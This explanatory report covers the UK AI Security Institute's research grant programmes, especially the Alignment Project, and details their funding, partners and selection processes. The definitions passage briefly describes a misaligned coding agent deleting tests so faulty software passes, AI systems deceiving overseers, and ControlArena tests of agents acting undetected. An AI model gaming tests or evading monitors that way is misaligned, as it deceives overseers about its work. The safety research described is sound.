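# The UK AI Security Institute's research grants and the Alignment Project

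## The AI Security Institute and its three grant programmes

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that studies the risks posed by advanced AI models and is best known for testing them. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Since 2024 it has also run three programmes that fund researchers outside government: the Systemic AI Safety Grants, the Challenge Fund and the Alignment Project.

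### Origin and status

The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team that had begun to assess the risks of advanced AI earlier in 2023. Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that the new body took over the taskforce's safety research and evaluations. The taskforce's other jobs, finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening British capability in AI, stayed in DSIT as policy functions. According to the AI Safety Institute, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, launched it at the AI Safety Summit in November 2023.

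The institute's founding policy paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), set out its mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. To do this, the institute would evaluate advanced systems, drive foundational research on safety, and pass information between governments, companies, academics and the public. The paper also states that the institute is not a regulator, does not certify any system as safe, and is not responsible for a company's decision to release a model.

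The institute also cannot force a company to hand over a model for testing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it depends on developers' goodwill and that only legislation could change this. They cite press reports that in September 2026 the White House asked American companies to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days.

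The institute's standing inside government has risen. On 30 November 2026 its directors published a letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*), and he cited their warnings before a parliamentary committee. Officials promised in 10 Downing Street's release about his appearance, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, that the institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. The institute was then still a research organisation within DSIT.

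### What its own staff do

The AI Security Institute now describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. Its *Our Research Agenda* (2025) divides its staff's work into research on risks and research on solutions.

The risk teams cover cyber attacks, dangerous uses of science, crime, systems that act without human oversight, AI's influence on people's opinions and behaviour, and the effects of AI as it spreads through society. The cyber team runs automated tests to gauge a model's skill quickly, then has specialists in hacking and AI work with the model by hand, because automated tests tend to miss what a sophisticated attacker could get out of it. The criminal misuse team wrote requests for help with crimes, reworded them to make a large set, put them to a range of models, and had another language model grade each reply as substantial help,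 insubstantial help or refusal. The institute acknowledges that this test covers little, since it uses only text, allows a single exchange, and measures whether a model complies rather than whether the help would be useful to a criminal.

On the solutions side, one team attacks the safeguards that developers build around their models, including early versions of a filter system from the AI company Anthropic. Another team has built ControlArena, a set of simulated workplaces that imitate the code and infrastructure of a leading AI developer, where researchers test whether an AI agent can do something forbidden without being detected. A third works on the mathematics of training honest systems. Under solutions, the institute also lists defining open problems and getting academics, non-profits and companies to work on them, which it does through published collections of research questions, called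 "problem books", and through grants.

### Four terms

The grant programmes use a vocabulary of their own, and four terms in it recur throughout.

*AI alignment* is research into making AI systems act as their developers and users intend, without harmful side effects. For example, if a company asks a programming agent to make faulty software pass its tests, an aligned agent would fix the software, while a misaligned one might delete the tests, which meets the literal request but leaves the software faulty. The institute's alignment team has started with honesty because a deceptive system could hide the information its overseers need.

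*AI control* is research into preventing harm from an AI system even if it is not aligned. Methods include restricting what the system can reach and having other models watch it. For the programming agent, control might mean withholding the company's passwords and having a second model inspect every change before it takes effect. The institute wrote in 2025 that the minimal measures then in use were arguably enough for existing models, but that it did not expect them to hold against systems far better at subverting them. It argues for alignment research on the same grounds, because whether a very capable system attempts harm matters a great deal if no one can reliably restrain it.

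*Systemic AI safety* is the study of risks that arise when AI is built into wider systems such as hospitals, markets, workplaces and infrastructure. When the government announced the first grants, it said researchers might, for example, look for ways to curb fake images by intervening on the platforms that spread them rather than the models that generate them.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The institute has sketched one for the claim that an AI agent used inside an AI company will not leak sensitive information. It relies on an exercise in which a "red team" plays the attacker. The case holds only if the red team drew out the agent's full ability to steal data, the protective measures work at least as well in real use as they did in the exercise, and the developer was cautious in using the results to estimate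 how likely a leak would be in deployment. Staff write such sketches partly to find out where evidence is missing, and a gap that is precise enough can become a research question for others.

### Why a testing body gives grants

A research grant pays for work that the researcher proposes, towards an aim the funder has published. In a procurement contract, the department decides what it wants and a supplier delivers it for an agreed price. An institute could sensibly use a contract to buy a set of hacking exercises by a certain date, but it could hardly buy a proof that some training method produces honest systems, because it does not know whether such a proof exists and so cannot write the specification.

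The AI Security Institute keeps fairly tight control of its Challenge Fund grants, judging by the terms on its *Grants* page. Applicants propose their own projects in response to a broad challenge statement, and the research should be work that would not otherwise take place. Successful applicants sign a Grant Funding Agreement. The institute then normally pays them monthly in arrears, once they have reported on agreed milestones, and it expects regular progress meetings.

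The institute's own staff have to do some of the work. In 2023 the UK government argued that only governments can run evaluations on matters of national security, because they require very sensitive knowledge. The institute also does not publish the full scope of its methods. But a university mathematician trying to prove a theorem about learning algorithms, or a sociologist studying how hospitals adopt AI, needs neither the sensitive knowledge nor the unpublished methods.

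The founding paper gave the main reason for a testing body to want such people's work. Ministers wrote that evaluations alone would not be enough to make AI safe and that there might be fundamental limits to what they can reveal, so they proposed that the institute both conduct and support research in directions others had neglected. A test may show that a safeguard fails without supplying a better one. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the institute wrote in a letter of November 2026 that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that it had found "no reliable evidence" that they would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

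Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing well over a year after the institute began funding research, list becoming a research funder among the things it should avoid. They worry about overstretching its technical staff, whom they regard as its most critical asset.

### The sequence of programmes

Donelan announced the systemic grants on 22 May 2024 at the AI Seoul Summit, which the UK co-hosted with South Korea. In the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds*, she called this the second phase of her plan. The institute now had its system for evaluating models, she said, and the next job was to make AI safe across society. Officials said the programme would broaden the institute's remit and run alongside model testing. Applicants had to be based in the UK, though the government encouraged them to work with colleagues abroad. The awards followed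 in 2025, and the institute counts the scheme as the first it delivered.

The Challenge Fund opened for applications on 5 March 2025. In the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, ministers presented it as the first grant fund created under the AI Security Institute, but that is true only counting from the institute's renaming less than three weeks earlier. Universities and non-profit organisations in Britain and abroad could apply. The fund was for research on protecting critical systems from failure, preventing misuse and keeping autonomous systems under human oversight, though applicants could also propose work on other aspects of AI safety and security.

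The Alignment Project began on 30 July 2025. The institute leads it, with a coalition of other governments, companies and philanthropic funders behind it, and The Alignment Project describes itself as a global fund. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, explained the need for it in the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*: alignment was urgent and short of resources, and progress was too slow for the pace at which AI was developing. The first awards came on 20 February 2026, as an international AI summit in India drew to a close. (That is the date in the text of the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*; the web page gives 19 February as its day of publication.)

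In fourteen months, the institute went from funding British research on the society around AI systems to funding research worldwide on how those systems behave.

### The change of name

The institute took its present name between the first and second of these launches. Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that took office in July 2024, announced it at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the word "security" reflected a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a criminal misuse team, which would work jointly with the Home Office.

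Kyle said in the same release that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. This is only partly right, because the institute's remit no longer covered bias and discrimination. The founding paper of 2023 had listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the things the institute would evaluate, and had suggested tools to detect bias in training data. Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) told the chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee in a letter that other DSIT programmes were dealing with such matters. Critics saw a larger shift. The research group AI Now Institute, in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, took the AI Security Institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards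 the use of advanced AI in defence and national security.

Ministers changed their justification for the grants more than the research they asked for. In Seoul they had talked about making society resilient and adapting institutions to AI. When they launched the Challenge Fund, they talked about national security and public confidence, which they said would lead to wider adoption of AI and economic growth. Yet the fund still covered the failure of AI in financial markets, healthcare and energy grids, and the AI Security Institute uses the same three examples to explain its systemic grants. This overlap is weaker evidence of continuity than it seems, because the institute's current description of those grants appears under its new name and may reflect the new emphasis. But the Seoul announcement had already listed cyber attacks among the dangers the grants were meant to address.

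The Alignment Project, launched five months after the name change, is better evidence that the new name did not confine the institute to crime and hostile states. It is a large programme on whether AI systems do what their makers intend. Kyle had allowed for such work in his letter, where he wrote that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from malicious users. Researchers could no longer expect support for work mainly about bias or free speech, and some projects on online misinformation, the government's own example in Seoul, would be close to that limit.

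The table gives the basic facts of each programme. The date shown for the systemic grants is the date of their announcement, which gave no opening date for applications and no limit per project.

| Programme | Opening date | Maximum grant | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | Announced 22 May 2024 | None stated at announcement | Make society more resilient to risks from the spread of AI |
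| Challenge Fund | 5 March 2025 | £200,000 | Answer open questions in AI security and safety, from misuse to human oversight |
| Alignment Project | 30 July 2025 | £1 million | Find ways to make advanced AI systems reliably act as intended |

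## Who paid, how much, and in what form

The highest official totals for the three programmes add up to about £40.5 million: £8.5 million for the systemic grants, £5 million for the Challenge Fund and £27 million for the Alignment Project. More than half of the systemic money depended on later rounds, and companies, charities and other governments put up part of the money for the Alignment Project, so the combined total doesn't show how much researchers received or how much British taxpayers paid. The table lists separately what officials promised, what applicants could compete for and what the institute has awarded.

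| Programme | Promised | Open to applicants | Awarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | Up to £8.5 million (May 2024) | £4 million (October 2024) | 20 projects; at most £4 million under the limit per project |
| Challenge Fund | £5 million (March 2025) | £5 million (March 2025) | No total on the institute's *Grants* page |
| Alignment Project | Over £15 million (July 2025), then over £27 million (February 2026) | £15 million when applications opened | 60 projects (February 2026); over £27 million, according to the project's website |

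### The systemic grants and the Challenge Fund

In May 2024 the UK government offered up to £8.5 million and said the most promising proposals would grow into longer projects and could receive more money. Applications opened on 15 October 2024 for a first phase, which DSIT valued at £4 million in the release *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* (2024). The department expected to fund around 20 projects with up to £200,000 each, and to provide the rest of the £8.5 million in later phases.

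The AI Security Institute went on to select 20 projects. Unless it exceeded its own limit of £200,000 per grant, the awards totalled at most £4 million, and they reached that sum only if every project got the maximum. An £8.5 million figure for this research therefore includes at least £4.5 million that the first phase could not have paid out under that limit.

All of this seems to have been public money. Officials mentioned no private donor, and the announcements list as delivery partners UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI.

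The UK government announced a single figure of £5 million for the Challenge Fund and opened it the same day. Grants run from £50,000 to £200,000. If the whole £5 million goes on grants, it could fund 25 projects at the maximum grant, 100 at the minimum, or 40 at the midpoint of £125,000.

Even a published total of awards could overstate spending, because the institute pays in arrears and a project that stops early or misses its targets may receive less than its award. The same is true of Alignment Project grants.

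### What the first £15 million consisted of

When the UK government launched the Alignment Project in July 2025, it described a fund with "over £15 million" in backing and three kinds of support. Researchers could get grants of up to £1 million and computing time, for which Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, offered credits worth up to £5 million. Private funders would invest in companies working on alignment. AISI also offered applicants help from expert researchers, according to *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*.

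Compute credits, unlike cash, cannot pay salaries, and their value depends on the project. A team that trains models could use up a large allocation, while an economist working on incentives may need almost none. Venture capital investors take a share of the company and hope to make money. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explained that universities and non-profits would typically receive grants, while companies might receive investment in exchange for equity. Only some of the partners were willing to consider companies. British subsidy rules also complicate large grants to businesses, since a business that has received more than £315,000 of the relevant kind of state aid in three financial years may be ineligible for more.

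It is unclear whether the £15 million included computing credits. The institute told applicants in August 2025 that it had £15 million "available for distribution to awarded research proposals", and separately mentioned a substantial compute budget "with AWS and other providers". On that wording, the credits were additional. But in February 2026 the institute wrote in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* that the enlarged fund supported "people, time, compute and collaboration", which suggests the total included computing. If the original £15 million included the full £5 million of credits, the cash available at launch may have been only about £10 million.

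The launch sum may also include money from investors. Geoffrey Irving (2025) described it on Bluesky as funding offered in partnership with other governments, industry, venture capitalists and philanthropists, but he did not break it down.

Press reports made the figures harder to follow. BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* put the whole fund at $29 million, roughly the launch figure in Canadian dollars. It also put the grant stream at $1.8 million, but that is about £1 million and almost certainly the limit for a single project.

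### The shortfall of November 2025

On 27 November 2025 Irving publicly appealed for more donors to the fund. He wrote that he and the institute's alignment team had reviewed more than 800 applications from 42 countries and found about 100 very promising, which left a funding gap of £13–17 million.

If he measured the gap from the £15 million already raised, funding all the promising projects would have cost £28–32 million, or about £300,000 each.

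On 20 February 2026 the institute announced another £12 million and six new partners: OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy. The new money covered between 71 and 92 per cent of the gap, which Irving had estimated at £13 million to £17 million.

AISI shortlisted 101 proposals and made awards to 60, leaving 41 without support. The extra money covered most of the funding shortfall but much less than most of the projects that had lacked funding. The selection board may have favoured expensive proposals, or some of the £27 million may have been computing credits or investment rather than grants. Some of the 41 may also have failed on merit, since expert reviewers assessed the full proposals in depth before the final decision. The published figures are too coarse to distinguish between these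 explanations, and they don't show that all 41 lost out for lack of money.

OpenAI's contribution to the extra £12 million is the only one whose amount is stated. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the company announced a grant of $7.5 million, which it converted to about £5.6 million, and said that Renaissance Philanthropy was supporting the grant's administration. The grant is 47 per cent of the new money and 21 per cent of the enlarged fund.

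The source of the other £6.4 million is less clear. The UK government referred to "additional support from Microsoft and others" but gave no amounts. Some of it may have come from the other new partners, and some from founding partners that increased their contributions or from the British government.

### The partners and what they gave

The Alignment Project has sixteen backers, including the AI Security Institute. The table shows what each has contributed, as far as the partners or the institute have made it public. "Not stated" means they have named the backer without describing its support.

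| Partner | Type | Joined | Form of support | Published amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | UK government; leads the project | July 2025 | Cash, advice from researchers | None |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Government | July 2025 | Cash, through CIFAR | C$1 million |
| Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) | Research charity | July 2025 | Pays the Canadian grants | Same C$1 million |
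| UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) | UK public research funder | July 2025 | Not stated | None |
| Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) | UK public research funder | July 2025 | Not stated | None |
| Amazon Web Services | Cloud company | July 2025 | Compute credits | Up to £5 million |
| Anthropic | AI developer | July 2025 | Computing, by one press account | None |
| Schmidt Sciences | Philanthropic funder | July 2025 | Not stated | None |
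| Halcyon Futures | Private funder | July 2025 | Not stated | None |
| Safe AI Fund | Venture investor | July 2025 | Probably venture capital | None |
| OpenAI | AI developer | February 2026 | Cash | US$7.5 million (about £5.6 million) |
| Microsoft | Technology company and AI developer | February 2026 | Funding, form not stated | None |
| Australia's AI Safety Institute | Government | February 2026 | Not stated | None |
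| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Philanthropic fund | February 2026 | Not stated | None |
| Sympatico Ventures | Investor | February 2026 | Probably venture capital | None |
| Renaissance Philanthropy | Philanthropic organisation | February 2026 | Helps administer OpenAI's grant | None |

The published amounts add up to about £11 million, counting the AWS credits in full. At least £16 million of the £27 million therefore has no named payer. The British government's share must be part of that remainder, but without a figure for it, outsiders can't tell whether the government or the donors provide most of the money for this state-run programme.

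The news site Transformer reported in *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* that both Anthropic and AWS would supply dedicated computing resources, but the government's launch release attributed the cloud credits to AWS alone. On the project's website, *The Alignment Project*, AISI offers credits for APIs as well as for cloud computing. API credits pay for outside programs to use a company's model, so an AI developer could easily donate them, but it is not public whether Anthropic supplied these.

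Australia's part is even less clear. The *About us* page of Australia's AI Safety Institute lists the institute's joint testing exercises with other countries, its sponsorship of a national forum on AI safety and its agreements with leading AI companies, but not a contribution to the Alignment Project. The institute may have given a modest sum, or something other than money.

The Canadian contribution is the best documented. CIFAR spent the money on researchers in Canada, although early reports, including BetaKit's headline, implied that it would go to Canada's British counterpart. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) announced four Canadian projects, each with $165,000 for one year and a possible extension for a second. Amii (2026), the Alberta research institute where two of the four lead researchers are fellows, gave the same figure and named CIFAR's programme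 as the source.

The first year of the four projects costs C$660,000. The remaining C$340,000 of the pledge would fund a second year for two of them but not all four, so CIFAR will have to choose or find more money if all four ask for an extension. Each grant is worth about £90,000 a year, near the bottom of the Alignment Project's usual range of £50,000 to £1 million.

Canada's arrangement is probably not the only exception to pooled funding. In its answers to applicants, AISI described the funding agreement as a contract between "the funder(s)" and the researcher's host organisation. It also recommended that projects it funded directly last four to six months, compared with six to 24 months for the Alignment Project in general. That distinction would make little sense if all the money had gone into one account. The Alignment Project is closer to a shared application process, with several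 funders drawing on the same list of proposals, than to a single fund.

### Available or awarded

When the government announced the first 60 awards in February 2026, it called the £27 million "available", as did AISI in its own announcement. However, AISI now states on the project's website that "over £27 million were awarded to over 60 projects" in the first round.

The two claims differ because a funder with £27 million available may award less and keep the rest for administration, extensions or another round. The website's text is later than the announcement, and "over 60" may mean that AISI added a few projects after February and committed the remaining money to them. Whoever updated the website may also have reported the size of the fund as the total awarded. Another page of the same site still describes "a global fund of over £27 million", which gives only the fund's size.

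The limits on each grant do little to narrow down the total, since 60 projects could cost anywhere from £3 million (at £50,000 each) to £60 million (at £1 million each). A list of the 60 grants with their values would settle the total.

The 60 projects would average £450,000 each if the whole £27 million went to grants. If the total includes £5 million of AWS credits, the average falls to about £367,000 in cash and other support. If the four Canadian projects are among the 60, and everything went to grants, the other 56 would average about £475,000 for their first year. I would treat £450,000 as a rough upper figure for the typical award. Individual awards vary widely, and the institute reports grants across the whole range from £50,000 to £1 million.

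### Large by the standards of the field

Alignment is a small field, so sums that are modest for a government matter in it. Transformer's analysis found that Open Philanthropy, then the largest philanthropic funder in the area, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. The Alignment Project's initial £15 million was worth about $20 million. At the exchange rate OpenAI used for its grant, £27 million is about $36 million, three times what Open Philanthropy spent on such projects in 2024.

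The comparison makes the Alignment Project look somewhat larger than it should, because its projects may run for up to two years and its total may include computing credits, while Open Philanthropy's $12 million is one donor's spending in a single year. Transformer also disclosed that Open Philanthropy is its own main funder. Still, OpenAI's description of the project as one of the largest dedicated efforts to fund independent alignment research is believable. It is not the largest in Britain, since Transformer pointed out that ARIA, one of the project's partners, had already committed £59 million to its own Safeguarded AI programme.

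### Companies paying for research into their own failures

OpenAI and Anthropic build the kind of model that the AI Security Institute exists to test, and they also support its largest grant programme, which funds research into how such models go wrong. Microsoft and Amazon are in a similar position, since they develop their own models as well as selling computing. This is awkward for the institute because its usefulness depends on its independence.

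An institute that needs a company's money may hesitate to publish test results that embarrass the company, even if nobody at the company asks it to. I think the grants add only a little to this risk. The institute already depends on developers' goodwill for access to their models, and a company could put far more pressure on it by withholding a model than by withdrawing £5.6 million from outside researchers. OpenAI also announced its money as a grant for independent research, not for the institute's own testers. Still, officials who need a company for both model access and a fifth of a flagship fund have two reasons to keep it friendly, and outsiders would find it hard to notice a softened test.

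The other worry is that a developer might prefer projects that support its own approach to safety over projects that could show the approach to be unsound. It might also prefer theory to research on its current products. OpenAI argued in its announcement that companies are best placed to do research that needs advanced models and a lot of computing power, and that independent researchers should pursue exploratory, conceptual and theoretical ideas. This division of labour is reasonable, since few universities could afford the computing, but it also suits OpenAI, because theoretical work on learning algorithms is unlikely to reflect badly on any particular product.

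OpenAI wrote that its money does not create a new selection process "nor influence the existing process", and only increases the number of already vetted projects that the fund can support. The dates largely support this. The institute published its research priorities in July 2025, closed applications on 10 September and set a 15 October deadline for full proposals. OpenAI announced its grant in February 2026. Unless it was involved long before that announcement, it cannot have shaped the research priorities, the pool of applicants or the first shortlist.

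The last step is less certain, because AISI's guidance told applicants that each funder in the coalition "may review and score applications according to their own criteria", and that final decisions would follow from these reviews. AISI repeated in its answers to questions that certain funders might apply additional scoring. This does not contradict OpenAI, which may have chosen not to score applications. But the protection in OpenAI's case is the company's word about its own conduct, not a rule of the programme.

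There are good reasons for such a rule, since a Canadian public funder has to be able to pick Canadian projects and an investor has to be able to judge whether a company is worth investing in. But the published guidance makes no exception for AI developers, though it would have been easy to include one. AISI promised to consider conflicts of interest from the first stage of assessment, but did not say whether this applied to donors as well as individual reviewers.

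The argument from dates does not apply to Anthropic, because it was a partner from the day applications opened. Jack Clark, one of its founders, welcomed the project at its launch and spoke of the need to understand how AI systems work, but his published statement does not mention how proposals were selected. Anthropic may have contributed only computing, which would have given it less reason to score proposals, but this is a guess.

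Besides scoring, developers can affect a research programme through its advisers and its publishing rules. AISI says the project's expert advisers guide its direction and research focus. One of them from the beginning was Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also sat on OpenAI's board. His expertise is a good reason to ask him, and I know of no evidence that he favoured OpenAI's interests, but his role gave OpenAI a connection to the project's direction seven months before it gave any money. AISI also told applicants that it would decide any restrictions on publishing case by case, depending on the source of the funds, and advised them to clarify requirements with their funder before releasing results.

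None of this is evidence that a company bought influence, and judging by the dates alone, OpenAI's claim is mostly credible. But outsiders have to take the rest on trust. The institute could remove most of the doubt by publishing the amount of each of the 60 grants, who paid for it and which funders scored the proposal.

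## How applications were judged and grants managed

The systemic grants and the Alignment Project each funded about 7 per cent of applications, but the AI Security Institute chose the winners differently. For the systemic grants, more than 150 outside reviewers drew up the shortlist. For the Alignment Project, the institute's own researchers read short outlines, turned down most of them, and coached the remaining applicants through a full proposal. The Challenge Fund also had two stages, but applicants could enter at any time.

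### Who could apply

Companies could apply to the systemic grants programme and the Alignment Project, but not to the Challenge Fund. The systemic programme drew applications from universities, businesses and non-profits, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*. One grant went to Newtons Tree, a health software company, and another to a project involving the science centre of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. The institute said applicants came from Britain and abroad. The foreign ones were probably partners, since lead applicants had to be based in the UK and each of the 20 winning projects includes a British organisation.

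The UK AI Security Institute's official notice, *AISI Challenge Fund*, gives no reason for excluding companies. British subsidy rules may be part of the reason.

For the Alignment Project, AISI accepted applications from universities, non-profits and companies in any country. A university qualified if its own country's research funding agency would fund it, and a non-profit qualified if it was registered as one in its home country. Companies faced extra terms, depending on which partner was funding the grant.

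The lead applicant needed an employment contract with the host organisation for the whole length of the grant. That ruled out most PhD students as lead applicants, though they could take part as collaborators. Researchers without an institution could also apply, and AISI said it would usually pair them with an organisation that could receive and manage the money. It also encouraged people it had turned down for the systemic grants or the Challenge Fund to apply to the Alignment Project.

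AISI invited applications from people "just beginning to explore" alignment, but warned career changers that approval was less likely without evidence of relevant work. In practice, the invitation was much better suited to established economists or mathematicians who had never worked on AI than to beginners.

Every applicant to the Alignment Project also had to pass due diligence. AISI checked that the organisation legally existed, assessed its finances and screened it using Spotlight, a government tool for checking grant applicants. AISI could reject an application over signs of fraud or financial instability, regardless of the quality of the research.

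### Outside reviewers for the systemic grants

The institute left most of the judging in its first programme to others. Two parts of UKRI led the assessment: the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which mainly funds university research, and Innovate UK, which supports innovation in business. More than 150 external reviewers assessed over 300 applications and shortlisted 82. An expert panel judged these on merit and potential impact. Siân John, an EPSRC member and chief technology officer of the cyber security company NCC Group, chaired the panel. The institute made the final choice of 20.

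There was one reviewer for every two applications, so even if three people read each application, the average reviewer had only about six to read and could give each one some care. Together, the 150 reviewers probably also knew more about hospitals, courts and telecom networks than the staff of an institute that tests AI models.

The last step is harder to assess because the UK AI Security Institute did not say in its announcement how many projects the panel had recommended. If the panel recommended 25, the institute removed only a few, but if the panel recommended 60, officials made most of the final selection themselves. The institute had a good reason to make the final decision, because it wanted a portfolio that covered many parts of society, and reviewers who score proposals one at a time may end up with five strong projects on the same subject.

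### Two sets of terms for the Challenge Fund

The Challenge Fund introduced the two-stage application process that the institute later used for the Alignment Project. An applicant first submitted an expression of interest (EOI), a short outline of the project. If the institute shortlisted it, the institute assigned a researcher, called a research sponsor, to help the applicant with a full application. The institute timed each step from the day the applicant submitted, so applicants didn't have to wait for a common deadline.

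At the launch, UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches Challenge Fund* reported that the institute would decide on applications within 12 weeks of submission. The institute's own *Grants* page and official notice differ from each other on the timetable and, more importantly for applicants, on the payment terms.

| Step | *Grants* page | Official notice |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to the EOI | 2–4 weeks | Up to 12 weeks |
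| Work with a sponsor | Typically 2 weeks | Agreed case by case |
| Decision on the full application | Up to 4 weeks | Up to 12 weeks |
| Start after signing the agreement | Within 2 weeks | Within 4 weeks |
| Payment | Monthly in arrears | At the end of the project, with part payments possible |

An applicant would wait eight to ten weeks for a final decision under the timetable on the AI Security Institute's *Grants* page, which fits the 12-week promise in the press report. The two waits alone could last 24 weeks under the notice's timetable, so the 12 weeks may have been the limit for a single stage.

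It is unclear which version applied to which grants. The *Grants* page advertises a June 2025 webinar, so it was updated after the March launch, and its quicker terms may be the newer ones. Each project is bound by its own Grant Funding Agreement.

Taking applications continuously lets researchers apply when an idea is ready, but it is less convenient for assessors. They can't compare a proposal with others that haven't arrived yet, so they have to decide whether it is good enough to fund, and a better one may arrive after the money has gone. The *Grants* page doesn't give the number of applications or awards for the Challenge Fund, so outsiders can't calculate a success rate from it.

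### Twelve hundred words for the Alignment Project

Applicants to the Alignment Project had from 30 July to 10 September 2025 to submit an expression of interest (EOI). AISI asked for a problem statement of up to 500 words, covering what the problem was, why it mattered, how the applicant would solve it and what was new about the approach. Applicants had up to another 500 words to describe their planned results and timing, and up to 200 for the budget. The online form enforced these limits. It also asked for the names of collaborators, up to five relevant pieces of earlier work, and the proposal's main research area.

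AISI judged the EOIs on five criteria:

- *Relevance*: the project had to serve the programme's aims and address a clearly defined problem.
- *Feasibility*: the applicant needed a workable method and a realistic plan for the time and money requested.
- *Innovation*: the research had to go beyond small improvements to existing work.
- *Actionability*: the project had to produce something tangible, and the applicant had to explain how others would learn of it or use it.
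- *Team and resources*: the researchers needed a suitable record, clear roles and a reasonable budget.

A proposal had to pass all five criteria to win funding, and the criteria can conflict. An attempt to prove a new theorem about honest AI systems may be highly original but hard to call feasible, because nobody can promise that the proof exists. A modest extension of a known experiment is more feasible but less original. Because a high score for originality could not make up for a weak plan, the rule favours proposals without an obvious weakness over bold ones.

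AISI softened this rule by telling applicants that it would consider EOIs as a whole and had no preference between theory and experiment or between quick and long-term results. It also said that a larger budget would not hurt applicants' chances if they could justify it. But it published no weights or pass marks for the five criteria, so applicants could not know how much risk it would accept.

The research sponsors reviewed the quality of the EOIs after an initial eligibility check. The UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* set the deadline for 10 September and the first results for 17 September, five working days later. More than 800 EOIs arrived. If most came in near the deadline, as applications usually do, the reviewers had to get through about 160 a day between them. The actual rate may have been lower, since some EOIs no doubt arrived earlier and AISI may have needed longer than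 it planned. Even so, the review was probably much quicker than the one systemic applicants received, and it decided the outcome for most proposals.

Unsuccessful applicants got no individual feedback, so a researcher who had failed to explain a good idea in 500 words would have to guess what had gone wrong. Applicants could revise a proposal and submit it to a future round, but AISI would reject an exact copy.

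### Four weeks with a sponsor

The 101 shortlisted applicants had until 15 October, four weeks after the planned date for first-stage results, to turn their outlines into full proposals. AISI had told applicants that three weeks was typical. Each worked with a research sponsor, who could help narrow the question, criticise the method, point out risks and match the budget to the work. The sponsor also read the full application before submission. According to AISI, applicants used this stage to improve their budgets, their plans for carrying out the work and their "theory of change", their account of how the research would eventually make AI safer.

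A sponsor's help is probably most useful to people from outside the field. A cognitive scientist may have an idea for a good experiment without knowing which problems alignment researchers have already solved, or how much computing the experiment needs. A sponsor can help fill these gaps, whereas an ordinary peer reviewer would mark the proposal down for them. But a month of advice from the funder's own researchers is likely to move a proposal towards what those researchers already believe, which is a drawback for a programme that wants new ideas. Applicants who disagreed with a sponsor could raise the matter with the Alignment Project team.

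AISI kept sponsors off the final assessment panel, citing "advocacy bias", because sponsors tend to become attached to projects they have helped to write. It also did not allow them to tell applicants the result. The panel made recommendations on the full applications, and a Selection Board Panel made the funding decisions. When AISI announced the awards, it referred to expert reviewers and a "moderation board", which are probably the same two bodies under different names. Individual funders could also score proposals by their own criteria.

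The sponsors were only partly separated from the selection. They had no vote in the final decision, but they had reviewed the expressions of interest, the stage at which most applicants were rejected. The independent panel could therefore choose only among proposals the sponsors had already advanced.

### Where most applicants lost

The table shows how many applications remained after each stage. The institute gives only rounded minimums for the number of applications ("over 300" and "800+"), so the true percentages in the shortlist and overall rows may be slightly lower.

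| | Systemic AI Safety Grants | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | Over 300 | Over 800 |
| Shortlisted | 82 (about 27 per cent) | 101 (about 13 per cent) |
| Funded, as a share of the shortlist | 20 (about 24 per cent) | 60 (about 59 per cent) |
| Funded, as a share of all applications | Under 7 per cent | At most 7.5 per cent |

Applicants for systemic grants had about a one in four chance of passing each of the two stages. The first stage, the EOI, mattered more in the Alignment Project, where it eliminated about 94 per cent of the unsuccessful applicants, compared with 78 per cent in the systemic programme. Alignment Project applicants who passed it had a better than even chance of receiving a grant.

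AISI intended some of this. It told applicants that it would shortlist EOIs by how likely they were to win funding, which makes sense when every shortlisted project takes up weeks of a researcher's time. It also spared the roughly 700 applicants who failed at the first stage from writing a full proposal and a detailed budget. But AISI therefore made most of its decisions when it had the least evidence, about 1,200 words per project.

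The fund grew from £15 million to £27 million during the process, so the high success rate at the second stage doesn't show that the panel was lenient. At the same average cost per project, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects, or a third of the shortlist, which is not far from the 24 per cent in the systemic programme. Much of the difference between the two programmes at this stage may therefore be due to the added money.

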